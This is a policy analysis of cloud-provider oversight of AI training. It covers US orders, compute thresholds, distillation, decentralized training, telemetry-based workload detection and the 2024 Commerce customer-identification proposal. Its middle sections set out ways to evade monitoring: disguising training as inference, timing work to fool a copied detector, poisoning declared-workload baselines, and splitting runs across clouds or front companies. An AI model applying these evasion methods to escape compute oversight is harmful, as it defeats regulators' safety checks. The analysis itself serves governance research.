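### Stopping hackers, holding back China and watching developers at home

US policy has used cloud providers for three purposes, and an argument for one purpose may be irrelevant to the others.

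The January 2021 order was about foreigners who rent American servers to carry out cyberattacks. Cloud providers can help because they deal directly with the customer: they can ask for identification, keep records that help investigators, and close the account. These checks have to cover small customers as well as large ones, since an attacker may need only one cheap server for a few hours. The case for this policy therefore doesn't depend on the enormous clusters used for frontier models, and a threshold in FLOP would miss nearly everyone the policy is meant to catch.

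To deny compute to China, a provider must know who is behind a customer and how much compute that customer is renting. The case for doing so requires only that Chinese developers would progress more slowly with less compute, so the government does not have to show that any particular model is dangerous. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, normally releases a major model every six months and expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. This is the company's forecast about its own business and may be pessimistic, but it suggests that rented chips abroad are hard to replace.

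If the US government wants to spot dangerous domestic models early, its oversight has to cover American customers, and preferably companies that train on their own chips. The amount of compute used in a training run also has to be a reasonable sign of danger, or the government will watch the wrong developers.

Egan and Heim proposed combining the three by building on the 2021 order, with light checks for all customers and thorough ones for the largest. A provider could then use one system for everything. But the policy was originally designed to catch hackers, and it lacked some of the powers needed to oversee AI training. Heim and colleagues noted that under the 2023 order and the proposed rules that followed, the government could make a provider restrict foreign customers with a record of malicious cyber activity. It had no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer from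 training a frontier model that someone might misuse later, and providers had to report large training runs on the cloud only when the customer was foreign.

### Whether compute is a good sign of danger

According to Barnett, a training threshold can work only if advanced models require large clusters that a government can monitor, and if models below the threshold are not dangerous.

Researchers disagree about how well these conditions hold. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) sorts them into those who support compute thresholds if governments apply them well, those who would avoid them, and those who would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk. The best-known critic, the AI researcher Sara Hooker, considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

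The most common objection is that training methods keep improving, so developers need less compute each year to reach the same level. Barnett cites estimates of this improvement ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about fivefold for Meta's Llama models, with a plausible range of twofold to tenfold.

How long a threshold stays useful depends on how fast efficiency improves. A developer that can afford only a hundredth of the compute used for today's best model would reach the same level in a little under three years if efficiency improves fivefold a year, or in just over one year if it improves sixtyfold.

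Sastry and colleagues replied that better methods reduce the compute needed for existing abilities, but the companies with the most compute also use those methods and will probably still be the first to reach each new level. This is a good answer for a government that wants to stay ahead of China, because a lead is relative. It works less well for domestic safety, because an ability that is dangerous in itself will still be dangerous three years later, when many more developers can afford it. The threshold gives the government valuable time to prepare, but it does not contain the danger.

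*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives the defenders some further support. It found that better methods save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, efficiency might have improved only about twentyfold, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware over ten years. This suggests that published averages exaggerate how fast the smallest developers are catching up. But 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP is a tiny amount of compute, which a leading 2023 chip could perform in about ten seconds. The result offers little reassurance about a developer just below the frontier, which would get most of the savings.

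Some specialised models need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and outperformed human experts at its task. The 2023 order addressed this with a separate threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thousandth of the general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A threshold this low can work for a field that officials already know to be risky, but for general-purpose models it would cover many harmless projects. Egan and Heim left specialised models to other safeguards for much the same reason.

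### Learning from someone else's model

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely do it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can also distill a developer's model, gaining abilities that took the original developer far more compute to produce. The competitor's cloud bill would cover training on the outputs but not training the model that produced them. Distillation makes the link between compute and capability so unreliable that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves distilled models out of its estimates.

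In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. According to the company, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The practice seems to extend well beyond these three companies. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output.

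Anthropic nevertheless sees distillation as a reason for chip controls. It argues that a developer still needs advanced chips to extract and use answers on this scale, and that some of the progress credited to Chinese ingenuity came from American models. The first point is plausible, but Anthropic did not estimate how many chips a campaign takes. It also competes with these companies and has long supported export controls.

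The events of November 2026 are also inconclusive. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays to Chinese models, including Z.AI's GLM-5.5, both to the new limits on overseas data centres and to stronger defences against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic. Since the two came at around the same time, it is hard to say how much each contributed. The episode does show that an IaaS provider is poorly placed to detect distillation, because the signs are in the questions that customers send to a finished model, and the developer that runs the model is in the best position to notice them.

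### Compute spent after training

Developers can also make a model more capable during inference, by letting it work longer on each problem or by having it produce many answers and choosing the best. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, the 2023 US order and Britain's voluntary code, and found that none attached a duty to inference. In the paper's illustrative example, an ability that would take 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training if the model answered in one attempt might take only 10<sup>24</sup> if it could make many attempts. In that case, a developer could stay far below a threshold and still offer a powerful system.

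Thresholds could count inference as well as training, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends, but when training ends, nobody knows how much inference future users will want. Ansari concludes that training thresholds remain a useful first screen and that governments should add controls on how people use models.

Barnett points out that if a model becomes dangerous only with a very large amount of inference, its user will need a large cluster, which a government may already be monitoring. Such monitoring covers some dangers better than others, because a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but one copy can run on a few. Someone running thousands of copies to do AI research around the clock would have to rent or own a great many chips, while a person using one copy to help plan an attack would seem like any other small customer to a provider.

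Inference is less of a problem when the goal is to deny compute to China, because a limit on the computing capacity a customer can rent applies whatever the customer does with the chips. Such a limit could be measured in total processing performance (TPP).

### Training across many sites

Cloud providers are useful to a regulator partly because large training runs have needed large, well-connected clusters. That requirement has loosened. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish between a company that spreads a run across several of its own data centres and a loose network of contributors who pool their machines over the internet.

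Large companies already train models across several data centres, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google with Gemini 1.5. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible run that would use ten gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Spreading a run across sites in this way doesn't make the developer much harder to find, because a few very large companies would still own or rent the sites and the total amount of compute would be no smaller.

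Pooling machines over the internet could be a bigger problem because no single company controls the hardware. The main technical obstacle is slow connections. At a typical home upload speed, the simplest method would take about 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. Newer methods let each group of machines work alone for hundreds of steps before comparing results, which can cut communication by a factor of 500.

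Even so, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest decentralized training runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest conventional ones. Their compute was growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they can gather enough chips this decade. Decentralized training is also less efficient, and a project with 10,000 separate participants might need six times as much compute for the same result.

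However, a project does not have to reach the frontier to escape a rule. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, is the largest collaborative computing project so far. Epoch AI calculates that a network with its peak speed could perform about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days. That is a fifth of the threshold in the 2023 US order, but twice the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. AI training would run less smoothly, because it needs much more communication between computers than Folding@home did. Still, the calculation shows that if a government keeps lowering its threshold to match better training methods, it cannot expect providers to see every project above it.

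The more immediate risk is probably a customer who rents from several providers at once. Training methods that need little communication make it easier to divide a run into parts that each look small. In one run over the internet, the participants exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, and a customer trying to avoid detection could wait longer or vary the timing. Kryś and colleagues thought that providers might still detect a divided run if they pooled their information, but that work on customer checks and monitoring was moving too slowly. They also expected chip controls to stay relevant, because dividing a training run does not reduce the compute it needs.

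### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or change it without repeating the original training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further to change its behaviour, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute of the original training. For a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, that would be less than 10<sup>24</sup>. A user could therefore remove a model's safeguards while staying far below a compute threshold designed for frontier developers.

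Ansari concludes that rules covering only the largest cloud companies would leave these models ungoverned. Kryś and colleagues are less pessimistic, because running a large model for many users still takes specialised chips, usually in big data centres, which most people cannot afford. This makes misuse on a huge scale harder, but it does much less to prevent misuse that needs only one copy of a model.

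Duties on providers can still help before a developer publishes a model, if the developer trains it on a cloud that the rules cover. Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, so a provider's report would have to reach the government during training, or at least before the developer put the model online.

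## What a cloud provider can learn about a customer's work

To verify what developers report, cloud providers need information of their own to check it against. A provider tracks which machines a customer uses so it can charge for them, and it monitors power, temperature and network traffic to keep the machines working. From these records it can estimate how large a job was and, with some error, what kind it was, but it usually can't tell what the customer was making.

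### What a provider already records

Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of a sample of large and small providers and conducted six interviews with providers. They sorted the information that might help a regulator into five groups.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider hold it? | Can the customer falsify or disguise it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account | Name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses, times of access | Yes | Much of it |
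| Bill | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Data centre | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, at a cost in speed |
| Server | How busy the chips are, how heavily they use their memory | Some providers do | Partly, at a cost in speed |
| The work itself | Code, training data, settings | No | Does not arise |

Billing records are the most reliable of these sources. A customer can open an account in a false name, but it cannot hide how many chips it uses, because the provider measures that use to charge for it. The provider also set up the network, so it knows which servers can exchange data quickly enough to train a large model together.

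The volume of traffic between servers is fairly easy to measure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) estimates that the links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second, compared with terabytes a second between chips inside a server, where a monitoring device would be very hard to install. Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a data centre, and some charge for it.

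How much a provider can see inside a server depends on the type of rental. Usually the provider's software runs underneath the customer's and can measure how heavily each chip is being used. With a "bare metal" rental, the customer gets the whole machine and is responsible for all the software on it. The provider still controls the network and can measure how much power the server draws, but it may have no software on the server.

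Providers also don't necessarily study these records. The Washington think tank CNAS wrote in June 2026 that providers probably collect some information about their largest customers, but that this amounted to "informal awareness" and that no binding rule required them to verify the information or share it with the government.

### Code, data and purpose

A provider's machines hold the customer's code, training data and model weights (the trained parameters), but its staff do not normally look at them. Providers' terms generally forbid this unless the customer agrees, the law requires it or the system needs maintenance. The machines may hold no record of the customer's purpose. Bills may not reveal it either, because a model that helps chemists find medicines could produce the same bill as one that helps them find poisons.

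Encryption makes it harder for a provider to see what customers store. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a legal study of privacy in the cloud, describes how Microsoft, Amazon and Google let customers encrypt their stored data. Microsoft and Amazon customers can also keep the keys themselves, so that the provider holds only files it cannot read.

Encrypting stored data does not protect it during processing, because a chip ordinarily has to decrypt data to work on it. Confidential computing protects data at that stage by running the work in a protected area of the hardware that the machine's operator cannot read. NVIDIA's H100 has such an area, as do many data centre processors from AMD and Intel. All three cloud companies offered confidential computing in 2025. Microsoft said it could not read customers' unencrypted data while the feature was on. Amazon said its staff could maintain these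 machines only through a short list of commands, none of which gave access to customer data.

Confidential computing does not hide how many chips a customer rents, for how long, or how much electricity the chips draw, so a provider can still estimate the size of a job. But it can't read the code to settle a doubtful case. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggested that it might be feasible within three years to check whether a model's weights keep changing in memory, as they do in training, but a provider could not easily use this test under confidential computing.

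The same hardware could also help a regulator, because the protected area can issue a statement about the work inside it that the customer cannot forge. According to Heim and colleagues, a developer might use this to prove that it ran a certain safety test or left a certain dataset out of training, without showing anyone the model. In 2024 nobody had fully tested these techniques in commercial use, and one method for verifying training data still required the developer to hand over sensitive information.

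### Estimating the size of a training run

A provider can turn a bill into an estimate of training compute with one multiplication:

Total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation here means the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves on average. It is the only term not listed on the bill or the chip's data sheet.

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 90 days. Each has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, and 90 days is 7.776 million seconds. If the chips ran at peak speed throughout, the total would be:

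20,000 × (9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × (7.776 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

At a more realistic utilisation of 40 per cent, the total is about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The same bill can therefore fall on either side of a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, depending on utilisation, and the customer would cross it at about 65 per cent. A provider that reports on capacity would report this customer, but one that reports on likely use would not.

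The word "utilisation" can be misleading. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of AI's demands on electricity networks, reports that accelerator utilisation in training often approaches 80 per cent. That figure measures how active the chips are, and an active chip can perform far fewer calculations than it is capable of. A provider that put 80 per cent into the formula would get 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, double the realistic estimate. Heim and colleagues assumed 34 per cent in an example of their own.

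The amount of computation also depends on the length of the numbers used, which the provider cannot tell from the bill. Some developers train large models partly with 8-bit numbers, which chips like the H100 process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. In that case the theoretical maximum would be about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and even 40 per cent utilisation would take the customer over the threshold.

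Measurements from the hardware can narrow the range. Chips contain counters that record how many instructions they have carried out. Power draw gives a rougher indication, although it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done. But even an exact count gives only an upper limit on the computation used for any one model, because the customer may have spent some of the time on experiments, failed runs or several smaller models.

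The developer can also calculate the figure from the model's size and the amount of training data. Training the usual kind of language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model with a trillion parameters trained on ten trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the customer in the example reported that total, the implied utilisation would be 39 per cent, which is plausible. If the customer reported 10<sup>25</sup>, it would be under 7 per cent, and the provider would have good reason to ask what the chips were doing the rest of the time.

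### Telling training from inference

A customer billed for thousands of chips may be training a model or serving a finished one to millions of users, which is called inference. Training and inference draw power differently. The chips in a training run work in rounds, so their power use rises and falls together, roughly once a second. Inference draws power more irregularly.

This affects how many extra servers an operator can safely connect to the same power supply, on the assumption that they won't all peak at once. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites data from cloud data centres showing spare room of about 21 per cent for inference but only about 3 per cent for training.

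Early attempts to classify customers' work automatically were promising but limited. Heim and colleagues cite a program that distinguished AI jobs built on ten different model designs with 95 per cent accuracy. They thought real conditions would be more varied than the tests, and that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed reliable classification of training, inference and other computing as an open question.

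Studies from 2026 have gone much further. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA chips report about themselves, such as temperature, memory use and power draw. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a probe clamped around a chip's power cables, which needs no help from the chip's software. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for a once-a-second rhythm in the electricity supply of a whole data centre.

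The fourth study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), started from what the customer had declared. It recorded the current a chip drew during permitted work and flagged anything that looked different, so the detector needed no examples of forbidden training.

| Study | Measurement | Test conditions | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in readings, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA chip models, with at most eight chips working together | 98.2% accuracy at telling training from everything else |
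| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the power cables, ten million times a second | 930 five-second recordings of one H200 chip, with 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks | 97% accuracy at separating training, inference and non-AI work, on models the classifier had not seen |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole data centre, at least twice a second | Simulated data only | At least 96% of undisguised training runs found, with 1% false alarms |
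| Kimpson | Current in the power cables, compared with recordings of declared work | 23.4 hours on one H200 chip, with a very small language model | At least 99.9% of five-second periods of training flagged, including disguised training |

These results answer the 2024 question only for small systems. None of the physical tests used more than eight chips at once, and a frontier run uses tens of thousands. Larger runs may be easier to spot. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 per cent of the disguised training that ran on several chips, because traffic between the chips revealed it. Their classifier was also over 99 per cent accurate on undisguised work running on chip models that were not in its training data.

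The simulated data centre made the task easier in one way, because a single job used 90 per cent of the computing power. The signal from a building shared by many customers would be harder to read, although a provider could meter each customer's servers separately. Because the detector picks up a repeating cycle rather than AI training specifically, other equipment with a similar cycle can also set it off.

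False alarms are a bigger problem for a provider than they appear from the accuracy figures. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mislabelled about 3 per cent of other work as training, so it would flag about 300 of every 10,000 jobs that involve no training. A provider could avoid most of these false alarms by first excluding customers whose bills are too small to matter. It could also tune the classifier to raise fewer alarms, but the classifier would then miss more training.

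More detailed measurement can slow the customer's work and reveal private information. Rahman and Tajdari describe another system, WAVE, which reads detailed activity counters and identifies types of inference with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy, but it adds 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time, which no customer would tolerate for long. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical measurements of chips to work out a model's design and weights, and to reconstruct users' text. A probe that samples millions of times a second is harder to reconcile with confidentiality than a power reading once a second.

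### Customers who disguise their training

A customer can disguise training by mixing short bursts of it into long stretches of inference. The version that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect also trained only a small set of added parameters, which shortens each burst. A classifier trained on other disguises but not this one detected it 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection to at least 98 per cent by adding a rule that checks for the brief dip in power when the model updates its parameters.

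Rahman and Tajdari gave their attackers a copy of the detector. In one method, the attacker trained only while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 30 per cent, and switched to other work whenever the estimate rose above that. Such tricks evaded the detector up to 94 per cent of the time. After the researchers retrained the detector on some of these tricks, it caught 43 to 87 per cent of the work that used others of the same type that were not in its training data.

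Disguising the type of work is expensive, though. Gargiulo and Kulp's four methods slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent. The most effective method in the simulated data centre was to vary the amount of work in each round of training. This hid up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs over a full day. In small-scale training tests, the same method required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result. A cloud customer would have to rent that extra compute, which would increase its bill, the evidence it can least easily falsify.

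Checking against declared work has a different weakness, which is that it relies on a recording of what that work looks like. Kimpson found that if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the detector could learn to accept training as normal. In one test, adding 18 five-second periods of training to 340 periods of permitted work was enough to make the detector miss training disguised in one particular way, and it raised no alarm that would have revealed the problem.

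Most of this research is about an outside inspector who does not trust the company running the data centre. A cloud provider checking its own customer is in a better position, because it owns the building and can install whatever meters it likes. On a normal rental, the customer also cannot tamper with the chip's built-in readings. On bare metal the customer might be able to, so the provider would do better to rely on measurements from the power cables and the network. If the provider is also the developer or its close partner, an outside inspector again has reason not to trust the company running the data centre.

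*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference could come to look more alike as their designs converge. Developers already improve models by having them produce many answers and training on the best, which combines long periods of inference with short updates. This ordinary method looks rather like the disguise that was hardest for the 2026 classifiers to detect.

### When a customer uses several providers

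A provider can measure only what happens on its own machines, which limits what it can learn even when nobody is hiding anything. OpenAI and Anthropic each rent from five companies, so none of those companies can measure its customer's total use. A neocloud that rents chips to Microsoft for resale may know that Microsoft is its customer but not who is using the chips.

A customer can use this to stay below a threshold. It could divide a training run among several clouds at once, or train a model partway on one cloud and then move it to the next. Either way, if a run of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP were divided equally among four providers, each provider would see a run of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, half the size of a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold.

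Heim and colleagues thought it would be difficult in practice to split a training run across providers so that each part stayed below the threshold. Each new generation of models needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so a developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough capacity. But a developer would need that many only for a run ten times the threshold, and could split a run slightly above it between two.

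*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes how providers could catch divided training runs by pooling their records. Each provider would flag any job that might be training, based on its total operations, its speed and the connections between its servers. The providers, or a central body, would then group the flagged jobs by customer and add together those that ran one after another, or that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the combined operations or speed were too high, they would inspect the customer.

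For this to work, providers would need to measure jobs in the same way and recognise the same customer under different accounts. Otherwise, a developer that set up a separate front company for each cloud would look like several unrelated small customers. Kryś and colleagues suggest monitoring which internet addresses a cluster communicates with and how much data it sends. This could partly solve the problem by revealing connections between accounts that are missing from their paperwork.

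Providers would also have to flag jobs far below the legal threshold, or the parts of a divided run would never reach the pool. For a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging at 10<sup>24</sup>. By the formula above, 130 H100s could theoretically reach that total in 90 days. They also want the speed limit low enough that anyone below it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model. For a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a three-year minimum would put the limit at the peak speed of about 1,070 H100s.

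These levels would cover many ordinary businesses. Seferis and Fist accept the extra inspections because they assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training and that few customers can afford it. The growth of the neoclouds has made that assumption less safe, and a flag at 130 chips would apply to far more providers than can host a frontier run.

Their study analyzes the scheme without testing it experimentally, and they identify one way to defeat it. If a developer could train parts of a model almost independently and join them at the end, the jobs would exchange too little data for anyone to connect them. Researchers have done this only with models much smaller than frontier models.

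Pooling also requires rivals to share information about their customers. Seferis and Fist propose replacing customers' names with coded identifiers, and Egan and Heim asked the US government to publish guidance on what competition law allows. Getting every relevant country to take part is probably harder, since a customer can run part of its training with a provider that does not report.

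## The 2024 proposal: identifying foreign customers and reporting large training runs

### Hackers on rented servers

A cloud provider may know a good deal about its customers but have no duty to check that information or pass it on. The first US attempt to create such a duty was Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien* (2021) described the order as closing a longstanding loophole in American IaaS. In remarks quoted in NTD's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Further Combat Malicious Foreign Cyber Activities*, O'Brien claimed that abuse of these services had "played a role in every cyber incident during the last four years". That is hard to believe of every incident, but his examples were serious and included the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers got into federal networks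 by hiding malicious code in updates to widely used network software.

Investigators had trouble keeping up with such hackers, who could rent an American server, attack from it and move to another before officials had obtained the first provider's records through the courts. Some hackers rented through foreign resellers, which buy capacity from an American cloud provider and sell it on. These resellers might never have asked who their customers were.

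The order required the Commerce Department to propose a duty on US providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and a power to restrict customers or countries that misused American servers. It relied on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that the president had declared in April 2015 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a law on foreign transactions during emergencies. Commerce asked for public comments in September 2021 and received 21, but it did not publish a draft rule until January 2024.

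By then President Biden had added AI through Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order told Commerce to make providers report foreigners who trained certain large AI models on their machines, and to extend the identity checks to foreign resellers. According to the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), the order was a further step in dealing with the same cyber emergency. This probably explains why the training reports were to cover models that could help with "malicious cyber-enabled activity" rather than dangerous models in general.

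Commerce combined the two orders in a 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. Its three main parts are an identity check for foreign customers, a report on large training runs, and "special measures" against customers or countries linked to cyberattacks.

### Which companies and customers the proposal covers

Under the proposal, a US IaaS provider is any "US person" that offers an IaaS product. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone located in the United States. American resellers also count as providers. The proposal covers an American company's foreign branches, which are part of the company, but not its foreign subsidiaries, which are separate legal entities.

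The exclusion of subsidiaries could matter a great deal. A European customer might, for example, sign its contract with an American cloud company's subsidiary in Luxembourg, which is not a US provider under the proposal. The subsidiary might still count as a foreign reseller if it holds an account with its parent and resells the parent's capacity. If it owns a data centre in Europe, the proposal does not seem to apply to it.

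Commerce defined IaaS broadly, to include free trials, virtual servers that share a machine, and "bare-metal" servers that one customer has to itself. Including bare-metal servers would probably cover many of the long leases of dedicated machines that fit the NIST definition poorly. Commerce also wanted to include proxy services, which pass on a customer's internet traffic, and content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors. These services are useful to hackers, but they fit awkwardly with the rest of the definition, which requires that customers be able to run software they choose.

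A foreign customer is any customer that is not a US person. The provider must also look at the customer's "beneficial owners", the individuals who own at least 25 per cent of it or exercise "substantial control" over it. The account is exempt only if the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons.

Suppose a Copenhagen start-up called Lindholt opens a trial account directly with an American cloud provider to test a few chips. Its two founders own 40 per cent each, and many small investors own the rest. Lindholt is a foreign customer, and both founders are foreign beneficial owners. Setting up a Delaware company to hold the account would not make it exempt, because the company's beneficial owners would still be foreign. But if both founders moved to San Francisco, they would count as US persons, and the Delaware company's account would be exempt.

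A company may also have no owner who meets the 25 per cent test. If Lindholt had five founders who each held 20 per cent of its shares, none would qualify as a beneficial owner through shares alone. The provider would have to decide whether any of them had substantial control, a term that Commerce left undefined and asked the public to comment on.

### What the provider would ask Lindholt

Each provider would have to write and follow a Customer Identification Program, a set of procedures for collecting and checking customers' details. Before opening Lindholt's account, it would have to obtain at least:

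- the company's name, including any other names it trades under
- its main address, the country where it is incorporated and the places from which it will use the service
- the names of its beneficial owners
- how it will pay and where the money comes from, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and a telephone number

The provider would also record the IP addresses from which anyone used or administered the account, with dates and times. It would need the same kinds of information about the two founders. Commerce decided against requiring national identity numbers because it judged that checking them would be very burdensome and unnecessary.

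The provider would then have to verify the details well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. It could use documents, other methods such as checking outside databases, or both. Commerce left the choice to each provider, which was supposed to fit the checks to its services, its customers and the risks. A small firm that hosts websites would not need the same procedures as a company that rents out thousands of AI chips.

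The provider's program would have to cover failed verification, setting out when the provider would refuse an account, what the customer could do while checks continued, and when the provider would close the account. Commerce was undecided about whether customers should get any access before passing, which is probably the most important detail of the scheme for a hacker who needs one server for a few hours.

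After opening the account, the provider would periodically recheck Lindholt's details, and Lindholt would have to report any new beneficial owners. The provider would keep its records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used, and only staff who needed the records could see them.

The checks also affect American customers, because a provider cannot tell who is foreign without asking. Commerce expected providers to collect basic details from everyone but to verify only foreigners. A foreign hacker therefore has a reason to pose as an American. The proposal addresses this only by requiring "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be a US person.

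### Foreign resellers

If Lindholt instead rented from a reseller in Stockholm, the American provider would have no contract with Lindholt, so it would have to make the reseller run an identification program that met the same standards. If Commerce asked for a copy of that program, the provider would have ten calendar days to supply it.

A provider that received evidence of a reseller neglecting its checks, or making no honest effort to prevent attacks, would have to start closing the reseller's account. If the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. This would make private companies responsible for enforcing an American rule abroad, where Commerce might have no direct way to enforce it. It would also give them a reason to avoid resellers they cannot easily supervise.

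American resellers would be responsible for their own checks but could adopt the program of the provider they bought from. Commerce offered this option mainly to spare small firms the work of creating their own program.

### What providers would certify to Commerce

The provider would normally keep Lindholt's details in its own files, where investigators could get them with a lawful request. It would send Commerce a certification form describing how it checked identities, detected cyberattacks and spotted large training runs by foreigners. The form would also give the number of the provider's customers, without listing them, along with its business in other countries and the names of its foreign resellers.

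The provider would state how many accounts belonged to foreign customers who had not passed the checks, when it had opened each one, what it was doing to verify the customer, and when it would cut off access if verification failed. It would renew the certification every year and report important changes to its business or procedures in between. A new provider would have to certify its program before accepting its first foreign customer.

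Commerce could then inspect a provider's program, demand an audit or tell it to correct weaknesses. It also planned to examine some providers more closely, based on how likely hackers were to use their services or foreigners were to train large AI models on them.

### How to earn an exemption

A provider could avoid the identification program by showing that it had an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program", in which staff look for signs of abuse, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, and respond to them. Responses could range from calling the customer to closing the account or notifying the police. A senior manager or the board would have to approve the program.

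The commerce secretary would decide on each exemption request after consulting the secretaries of defense and homeland security, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence. A provider would have a stronger case if it voluntarily cooperated with investigators and joined other companies in sharing threat information in ways that protected customers' privacy. The secretary could exempt a single foreign reseller or a type of account in the same way, and could withdraw any exemption at any time.

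The exemption makes sense for catching hackers, since a provider may learn more from a customer's behavior than from a passport. It makes less sense for AI, where a company training a large model may do nothing that looks like an attack, and the provider needs to know who the company is to report it. Commerce seems to have seen this problem, because an exempt provider would still have to report large training runs, including the foreign customer's identity.

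### When a training run becomes reportable

Lindholt now raises a large sum and signs a contract to rent 20,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for 90 days. The provider would have to report any deal with or for a foreign customer that "could result" in someone training a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks.

A reportable model has the technical features of a "dual-use foundation model", or other features of concern, and can help a hacker in at least one of the ways on a list that includes finding weaknesses in software, choosing targets, writing deceptive messages and spreading disinformation. A dual-use foundation model is trained on broad data and has at least tens of billions of parameters and many possible uses. It also performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to perform well at them.

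Nobody can apply such a test reliably before a model exists. Commerce therefore planned to publish the technical conditions separately, in "interpretive rules" that it could update as the technology changed. The conditions might include a minimum amount of training compute, but the proposal contains no figure. The obvious candidate was the 2023 order's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Leaving the figure out would have let Commerce change it quickly, but companies commenting on the proposal could not tell how many training runs they would have to report.

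The proposal also defined training broadly, as "any process" by which a model learns from data using computing power. Read literally, this includes fine-tuning. If Lindholt downloaded a very large open model and fine-tuned it on a few hundred chips, its provider might have to report the job, depending on how Commerce wrote the technical conditions.

Commerce gave four examples of reportable transactions:

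1. A foreign company signs an agreement to train a large model on a US provider's machines.
2. A US company invests in a foreign developer, partly in the form of cloud credits, and has reason to believe the developer will use them to train a large model.
3. A US company agrees to train a smaller model for a foreign customer, but learns after training begins that the model will meet the conditions after all.
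4. A US company trains a large model for a foreign customer on equipment housed in another company's building. The company doing the training has to report it, not the owner of the building.

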